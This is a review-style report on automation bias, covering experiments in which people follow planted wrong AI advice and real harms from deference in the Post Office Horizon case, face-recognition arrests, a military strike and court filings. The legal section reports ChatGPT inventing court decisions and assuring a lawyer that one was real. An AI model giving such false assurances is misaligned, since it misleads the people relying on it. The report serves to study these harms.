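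Past accuracy strongly affects how people treat a system. The more reliable it proves, the more they trust it and the less ready they are for its mistakes. First impressions also matter. In one experiment, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Another experiment found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, though they seldom assume that one colleague is reliable because another was. A clerk who has found a translation tool reliable might therefore trust an AI benefits system before seeing it work.

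Fluent writing probably increases reliance too, because people tend to believe a statement more readily when it is easy to read. The review has only indirect evidence for this, reporting that longer explanations can seem more plausible and that some people trust a system more after receiving any explanation. Most of the systems in the experiments gave a label, a score or a highlighted image rather than written prose. A language model can write a clear argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so ease of reading is a poor guide to accuracy.

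Advice influences people more when they see it before forming their own view. In a study of judgements about a defendant's guilt, participants who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The first number or answer people see becomes an anchor, and they tend to look for evidence that supports it. But doctors who formed a view first sometimes stuck to it when the AI correctly disagreed, and agreement from the AI could make them too trusting later. Showing the AI's advice first improved the doctors' accuracy overall, although it also made wrong advice more influential. The better order therefore depends partly on how often the system is wrong and how bad its errors are.

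Time pressure generally worsens automation bias. In an experiment with 40 people, those who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, while those who had longer to study the problem beforehand trusted themselves more. The effect varied by task, and people resisted the AI's suggestions more on spatial puzzles than when estimating quantities. In the trial with pathologists, time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

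Professional expertise is the most consistent protection in the review. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors, those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice about wounds. But expertise seems to help less with errors of omission. In one study, inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission than experienced ones, but about as many errors of omission. An older study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite even found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experts can recognise bad advice, but this skill is less useful when the machine gives no advice.

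How much people rely on AI advice can vary with their knowledge of AI, which is separate from their knowledge of the job. In the study that asked 9,000 participants to identify aircraft, those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice. Those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge struck the best balance between accepting and rejecting it. A short introductory course could conceivably do harm if it only raised people's knowledge from low to moderate.

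### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is a settled tendency to reject correct machine advice. Dietvorst and colleagues described it in 2015, after finding that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than they were. A student in the 1999 flight simulation who ignored the aid would have avoided nearly all the errors it caused, but would probably have given about 84 correct responses instead of 89.

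Whether people see a machine's mistakes helps explain why they trust some machines too much and others too little. People often begin with high expectations. In a 2002 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Such expectations can last for years if a machine's mistakes stay hidden, but one obvious mistake can cause a lasting loss of trust, especially if it comes early. Explaining why the aid might err raised participants' trust again, even though the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as they did. Trying to reduce people's distrust of a machine can therefore easily lead them to trust it too much.

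Klingbeil and colleagues suggest that people turn to machines for calculation and other tasks that seem objective, and to humans for social, emotional or ethical judgements. The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, since some of the medical experiments found both excessive trust and excessive self-reliance on the same task. Experts may be more averse to machine advice because they have well-practised methods of their own and more confidence in them.

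People's stated opinions of a machine may not match how they act on its advice. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but followed it anyway. A survey at the benefits office could therefore find that many clerks are sceptical of the machine, even if they approve nearly everything.

Three of the 35 studies found no general automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought and to question advice that didn't. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than a similar score for a teacher with a Dutch one. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies don't explain why people elsewhere follow wrong advice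 despite their doubts. Both patterns probably occur, and selective agreement is also worrying. A clerk who suspects one group of fraud could accept every refusal for that group and question every approval. If the office counted only how often its clerks disagreed with the machine, the clerk would seem to be checking carefully.

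## Experiments in which people are given wrong AI advice

To measure the harm from wrong advice, researchers need to know how people would have decided without it. Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends refusing an eligible family, and 40 of 100 clerks refuse. If 30 would have refused anyway, the advice changed only ten decisions. A good experiment therefore includes people who get no advice, or has the same people decide similar cases alone. It should also measure how much correct advice helps, since real tools give both.

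The gain is the rise in accuracy, compared with working alone, when the advice is right. The loss is the fall in accuracy when it is wrong. If a share e of the advice is wrong, average accuracy changes by:

(1 − e) × gain − e × loss

The tool raises average accuracy if e, the share of its recommendations that are wrong, is less than gain ÷ (gain + loss). For example, with a gain of 10 percentage points and a loss of 30, it helps on average only if fewer than one in four of its recommendations are wrong. Few experiments measure both the gain and the loss.

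### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in all and used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, a notebook and a pencil cost €2.20 together, and the notebook costs €2 more than the pencil. Many people answer that the pencil costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

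Each person had seven puzzles. Those with AI help had a chatbot on the screen, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first and third experiments:

| Experiment | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Gain | Loss |
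|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 14.3 |
| Third, no reward | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| Third, with reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 16.8 | 18.7 |

By the formula above, the chatbot in the first experiment would have raised average accuracy as long as fewer than about 64% of its answers were wrong. About half were wrong, and people with access to it answered roughly 51% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46% for people without it. Accuracy could rise despite so many wrong answers because people working alone missed more than half the puzzles, and bad advice can't lower someone's score on a puzzle they would have missed anyway.

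The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who didn't. Confidence among people with the chatbot did not fall reliably when more of its answers were wrong.

### What the 80% figure counts

In the first experiment, when people opened the chatbot on a puzzle for which it had a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This result is widely quoted as people following wrong AI advice about 80% of the time, but it leaves out the puzzles on which they didn't open the chatbot. They opened it on 52.8% of such puzzles, so they followed the wrong advice on about 42% of the total. Across all three experiments, people adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of the chats they opened on these puzzles.

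Neither figure shows how often the chatbot misled people, because many people give the same wrong answer without help. Someone who had already settled on 20 cents before seeing the chatbot agree still counts as having followed it. The fall in accuracy, 14.3 points, is a better guide. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, the whole fall came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they opened it, a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles. So for every 100 times people opened the faulty chatbot, they gave its answer about 80 times, but it turned a right answer into a wrong one only about 27 times. The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of about 46 points.

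Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. They classified people who consulted the faulty chatbot and gave its answer as surrendering, and those who rejected its answer and solved the puzzle as offloading.

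This measures what people typed, which is weak evidence of how hard they thought. Someone might have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Participants who trusted AI more were more affected by the faulty answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less affected. That pattern is consistent with surrender, but it could also arise if some people were better at spotting a bad argument.

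### Time limits and rewards

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had a limit of 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It barely changed how often people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). But people with the limit were worse at finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one.

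Correct chatbot answers were especially useful under the time limit. People who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when its answer was right and only 12.1% when it was wrong. Because they chose to use it, their scores aren't fully comparable with everyone's unaided score, but the 59-point gap is much too big for that choice to explain.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would help people reject wrong AI answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, while people without rewards or feedback rejected 20%.

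Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduced cognitive surrender. By their measure that is true, but the rewarded participants also did much better when working alone. With wrong advice, they scored 18.7 points below their unaided level, compared with 11.7 points for the other participants. The difference between these losses may be chance, because the unaided scores in this experiment come from one puzzle per person. Rewards improved people's performance with or without the chatbot, but there is no sign here that they made wrong advice less harmful.

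The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may be harder to reproduce at work, because a benefits clerk might not hear about a wrong refusal until the family wins an appeal months later.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best not to answer a hard question. A clerk who can't tell whether a family qualifies can ask for another document or pass the file to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how the availability of an AI answer affects this caution.

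In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so the experiments measure only the harm from using AI, not the benefit. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the model declined 6% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers written in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%.

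In the third experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When people won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice a little less often and got 17% right, still about half the score of people with the same stakes and no AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. Without money at stake, the advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%.

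People had little to check the advice against when answering these questions, and film trivia is an unusually harmless subject. Some better models also answered most of the questions correctly. Even so, the experiments show a harm that the other studies miss. If researchers score only right answers, they treat "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake, although a clerk who asks for another payslip does much less harm than one who wrongly refuses the claim.

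### Radiologists who trusted a simulated system

Professionals might resist wrong advice better because they know their subject. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

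| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They resisted the AI's wrong suggestions best but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

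The 60-point fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice, and the experiment can't separate the two because nobody read the images without suggestions. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right alone, right advice raised their score by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have got 40% right alone, right advice raised it by about 40 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 20. The wrong suggestions also came with different images, which may have been harder. The experiment shows that the suggestions had a very large influence on the readers, but it doesn't show whether the readers would have been better off without them.

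In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scans normal in only 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that long experience gives complete protection, particularly as the highly experienced readers in the mammography experiment did so badly.

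Both experiments mostly concern errors of commission. Taib and colleagues (2026) studied omissions by tracking the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the AI hadn't marked them. This supports the explanation that people make omissions because the lack of an alert from a machine shifts their attention elsewhere.

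### Doctors with training in AI

If people follow wrong advice because they don't understand AI, teaching them about it should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

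Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got its unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put mistakes into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice.

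Doctors given the unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given the flawed advice were also less likely to put the correct diagnosis first (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

These scores are averages over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the difference there was about 28 points. But as with the mammograms, that compares wrong advice with right advice. No group worked without AI, so some of the 28 points may come from correct advice raising the other group's scores.

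The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to mistakes they were qualified to recognise. It cannot show that training doesn't work, as is sometimes claimed, because every doctor in it was trained, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, prompted doctors to be careful at the moment of decision.

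### Answers now, missed errors later

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and interspersed wrong advice with correct advice. At work, a person may use a tool for months before it makes a serious mistake, and their experience with it until then could affect whether they notice.

Spatola's *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024) compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions for doing the task, the answer alone, or both. A later article for policymakers, Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

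At the benefits office, a system that gave direct answers would show "refuse" on the clerk's screen. Instructions would instead have the clerk find the monthly income on the payslip and compare it with the limit in the law. A clerk following instructions is slower but still looks at the evidence each time, and has a fair chance of noticing when the system gets a number wrong. Instructions can also be wrong, for instance if they quote the mistyped income limit.

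An office that tested both versions for a week would probably prefer direct answers, because the clerks would finish more files. The harm would appear only after the system failed, so testers wouldn't see it in a short trial with a working system. They would have to let people get used to the tool and then give them errors to find.

### Does the person add anything?

So far this section has looked at whether AI advice makes people better or worse. A manager might instead ask whether a person improves on the machine.

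*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run in late 2023 with 50 American doctors. Each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

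GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, that was 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it, though the interval runs from 2 to 30 points because the model attempted the cases only three times. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored much lower than the model, at 76%, but the researchers didn't formally test that difference.

This looks like under-reliance, since GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than the doctors and having access to it hardly helped them, but there are other possible explanations. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own, and 16 of the 25 with access had used such models less than once a month, if at all. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because doctors earned points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model can do without getting tired or running short of time. And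 in every case, somebody else had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. As an invented example, if a person gets 70% of cases right and the AI gets 80%, together they might get 76%. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

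This makes sense, because people can improve on a machine only if they know when to overrule it, and someone who is usually less accurate than the machine will often be wrong about that too. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people chose among options, and more promising results in tasks where people created something.

These findings come from GPT-4 and older systems. Later evidence is more favourable to doctors who use AI. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five complex cases that involved choosing tests and treatments. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it, so the disappointing result in Goh's trial doesn't apply to all medical reasoning. Models have also improved greatly since 2023, so doctors probably have less to add to the diagnosis of a written case. That improvement is little guide to how well AI works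 for patients who forget to mention a symptom or can't describe it.

The average score is also a poor measure of the value of a human check. A clerk who makes the system slightly less accurate on routine claims may still be worth having if they catch a wrongful refusal that would leave a family homeless. Clerks' ability to catch such errors has to be measured separately, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that they would often miss them.

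### How a better average can hide harm

Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims. Its new AI system is right about 950 of them and wrong about 50, all from self-employed parents whose income changes from month to month. The system treats their best month as typical and recommends refusal. The office has good records of how many mistakes its clerks made on such claims before the system arrived:

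| Claims | Clerks' errors without the system | Clerks' errors with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 950 on which the system is right | 90 | 38 |
| 50 on which the system is wrong | 10 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 78 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.2%, and the office could truthfully announce that its clerks make 22% fewer errors. But the self-employed families receive four times as many wrong decisions as before.

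The errors may also differ in seriousness. If a mistake on an ordinary claim costs €300 to correct, and a wrongful refusal costs a self-employed family €5,000, total losses rise from €77,000 to €211,400. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures in aviation, health care and nuclear power.

The office may still have reason to keep the system, since the 950 other families are better off. It could use the system for employees with steady wages and have clerks decide the self-employed cases without it. But it would first have to count errors separately for each group.

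### How far laboratory results carry

The experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. The advice was wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time causes nine extra errors in every 100 decisions, while one that is wrong 2% of the time causes 0.6. The total harm at work therefore can't be estimated from the total harm in these experiments.

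The harm measured from each error may carry over better to real work, and could even be greater there, because people check a tool less once it has been right many times.

The effect of wrong advice also depends on which cases it covers. Researchers choose which cases get wrong advice, and may choose ones that people would normally get right. A real system's errors might be concentrated in cases that are hard for everybody, where following it would add few mistakes. They might instead be in cases that are easy for a person, where following it would add more. The mistyped income limit is an example, since any clerk with the correct figure could catch it. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are unusual because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people find most tempting.

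Several of the medical findings depend on very few people. The five most experienced radiologists averaged 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, but given how much their scores varied, the true average for such radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 57%. For reasons like this, Sánchez treats that experiment, the eye-tracking study and the trial of trained doctors as early signals.

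Laboratory readers also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and they see an unusual mixture of cases. In a reader study by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half the women had cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds about five or six cancers in every 1,000 women.

Part of the effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital considering replacing a colleague's second opinion with an AI system should therefore compare the two advisers, since the colleague will sometimes mislead people too.

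A trial of a real tool with real patients is the best check on these findings, because its results include both the help and the harm. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

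Wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists in a laboratory, yet radiologists can still do better with AI in a well-run screening programme. The programme used one system that made few errors, on a narrow task where a radiologist could look at the marked spot and judge it. A benefits office with a chatbot that writes persuasive reasons for refusing a claim can't assume that the chatbot makes few errors or that staff can judge its output unless it has tested both.

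## Harm from deference in courts, policing and war

Experimenters can plant wrong advice and compare people who saw it with people who didn't. Real cases rarely allow that comparison, so investigators have to work out afterwards what the machine got wrong, what contrary evidence was available, who could have checked, and what discouraged them from checking. Critics have blamed blind trust in computers for wrongful convictions in the British Post Office case, invented citations in court filings, mistaken arrests in the United States and the bombing of a school in Iran. That explanation fits some of these cases much better than others.

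### The Post Office and its accounting software

In the late 1990s, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon did not use AI. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

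Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. One bug, which came to light at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, kept the screen for recording a cash delivery open when it should have closed, and each press of the Enter key then recorded the same delivery again. If Horizon recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, it would count £32,000 and show a shortfall of £24,000. A delivery slip could expose that error, but other faults arose in records that subpostmasters couldn't see. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely.

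More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives over 700, which seems to cover only the Post Office's own prosecutions. A public inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

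The number of convictions was itself a warning. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. From 1999 there were more than 50 a year. Some of the increase may have come from the new system catching thefts that paper accounts had missed, but Horizon should still have been examined when so many people with clean records seemed to turn dishonest just as it arrived.

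Subpostmasters were in a poor position to do that, because Fujitsu had the technical records and the Post Office controlled access to them. Many reported that the figures looked wrong, but the Post Office's helpline told some callers that nobody else was having trouble. Some of the accused pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge and a likely prison sentence, so no court tested the figures in their cases.

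The law made computer evidence even harder to challenge. Until 2000, an English prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change, which took effect the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

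There is a reasonable case for such a presumption, because without it a defendant could demand expert evidence about every phone record and till receipt. In principle, a defendant can also rebut it by producing evidence of a fault. But a subpostmaster needed Horizon's error records to show that Horizon made errors, and the prosecutor did not have to prove that the system was reliable until the defendant had found a fault in it. Probable Futures, a group of academics, argues that the burden of proof should shift to the prosecution and the software's developers.

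In January 2025 the government asked for views on reform in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It was considering removing the presumption for certain types of digital evidence. BCS, the professional body for IT, replied that the presumption was increasingly unfit for purpose, while the judge from the Horizon civil trial warned that there was no simple replacement, as Computer Weekly reports. The call for evidence has closed and did not itself change the law.

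Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024. By mid-2025 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion in redress to thousands of people, but many claims were still unsettled. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, made 19 recommendations for speeding up and improving redress. They included free legal advice for some claimants and an agreed definition of "full and fair" compensation, according to NEN's *Post Office Scandal* (2025).

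Faith in a computer doesn't explain all of this. According to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew about bugs in Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". They defended the system because admitting the faults would have cast doubt on the prosecutions and on the organisation's accounts, not because they deferred to it. Automation bias better explains the behaviour of a junior investigator or a juror who knew nothing about the bugs and assumed that the printout was right.

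### Citations to decisions that don't exist

Court filings cite earlier decisions to show what the law is. A citation has a regular form, with two names, a volume, a page number and a year, so a language model can easily produce a convincing one for a decision that no court made.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with fake legal content generated by AI. The list had 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 1,352 in an archived copy from April 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that analysed the list.

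The count in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is useful, but it can't show how often people fail to check AI output, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where the court never confirmed that the material came from AI. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. Many of the people in it represented themselves. Some of the growth in the count must also come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented material.

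The first widely publicised case of this error came in Roberto Mata's New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. In early 2023 one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it supplied several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz put them in a brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. He and LoDuca filed text generated by ChatGPT as extracts from the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

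Three different failures led to that result. Schwartz at first didn't look for the decisions in a reliable source, which fits the weak form of automation bias. LoDuca trusted a colleague he had worked with for decades, and the same thing could have happened if Schwartz had made the mistake without AI. After Avianca's lawyers objected, both men had good evidence that something was wrong, but they stood by the citations to protect themselves. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith by doing so, and said that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

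The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would teach other professionals to be careful, an assumption he now calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Courts have since imposed harsher penalties. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with invented citations. He had found the brief persuasive until he tried to read the decisions it cited. That summer a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because she thought fines and embarrassment were not stopping the practice.

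Looking up a citation usually takes a minute or two, so checking a brief with 30 of them takes about an hour. A lawyer who skips this risks being fined, losing a client and perhaps losing their licence. Skipping the check therefore makes little sense as a deliberate risk, unless the lawyer believes that the chance of an invented citation is close to zero. Schwartz told the court that he hadn't understood that ChatGPT could make cases up, an excuse that was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. Haste and indifference probably explain more of the recent cases.

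Specialist tools that search real decisions before answering reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites research that found errors in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers. If each answer had a separate 17% chance of being wrong, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Some wrong answers cite a real decision that doesn't support the point, so a lawyer who checks only that the case exists would miss the error.

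### Arrests after a wrong face match

Police face-recognition software converts a face in a photograph into a set of numbers and looks for the most similar sets in a database of licence photos or mugshots. It returns a list of candidates, which may not include the culprit.

A large database makes chance resemblances likely. Suppose the software compares an image from a shop camera with photos of 10 million people, and wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. It will wrongly match about ten people. Even if the thief is also in the database and the software finds him, only one of about 11 matches is right. Police therefore need other evidence to tell which candidate, if any, committed the crime.

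Police have often asked an eyewitness to check a facial recognition match. An officer puts the suspect's photo among several others and asks the witness to choose. But the software selected the suspect for looking like the person on camera, so an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. The witness seems to confirm the match independently but may only be noticing the same resemblance.

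In each of these documented American cases, police had or could have obtained evidence against the match:

| Person arrested | Apparent confirmation | What police did not check or gave too little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Resemblance to a photo on a fake licence | Parks was about 30 miles away; fingerprints and DNA from the scene pointed to someone else |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A security contractor who had seen only the video picked his photo | Where he was at the time of the theft |
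| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The victim picked her photo, which was eight years old | She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described a pregnant robber |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | The victim picked his photo | He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she described; his phone's location put him miles away |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | A detective compared her photos with bank footage | Bank records put her in Tennessee, over 1,000 miles from the crime |

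Police in Fargo, North Dakota, investigating a bank fraud, obtained a warrant for Lipps's arrest after a face-recognition match. She spent more than five months in jail, mostly in Tennessee waiting for transfer. Her lawyer requested her bank records, which investigators had not done, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve 2025. The case became public in March 2026.

In January 2025, the Washington Post reviewed eight wrongful arrests, including several of those above. It found that police could probably have ruled out most of the people with basic work, such as checking an alibi, comparing tattoos or following up fingerprints. Because these checks were so simple, the cases are better evidence of automation bias than a case where the contrary evidence took months to find. In Robert Williams's case, the report that accompanied the match included a warning that the match was not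 a positive identification or sufficient grounds for arrest.

Several things discouraged officers from checking. They had a name and a witness, and a busy detective with both may see no reason to keep investigating. The detective usually loses nothing by a mistaken arrest, and the person who suffers from it is a stranger. Defendants may never learn that a computer suggested their names. Probable Futures argues that prosecutors should have to treat such technology's error rates as evidence that could help the defence.

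Detectives arrested the wrong people because of mistaken witnesses long before computers could compare faces, so automation explains only part of the failure. The software still clearly contributed to the harm, because without a match Lipps would almost certainly never have been a suspect in a city she says she had never visited. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

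### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children. The US government has neither publicly accepted responsibility nor released its findings, so most of what is known about the decision to strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

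American records listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been part of a military compound in 2013, but satellite images from 2016 showed the school fenced off from the compound, with its own entrance. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them. But the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and nobody corrected the record.

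Planners entered the site, still wrongly classified, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and uses AI to help choose targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. The school became a recommended target for the first day. If this account is right, Maven, like the benefits system with the mistyped income limit, may have processed its data correctly but did not detect that the data was wrong.

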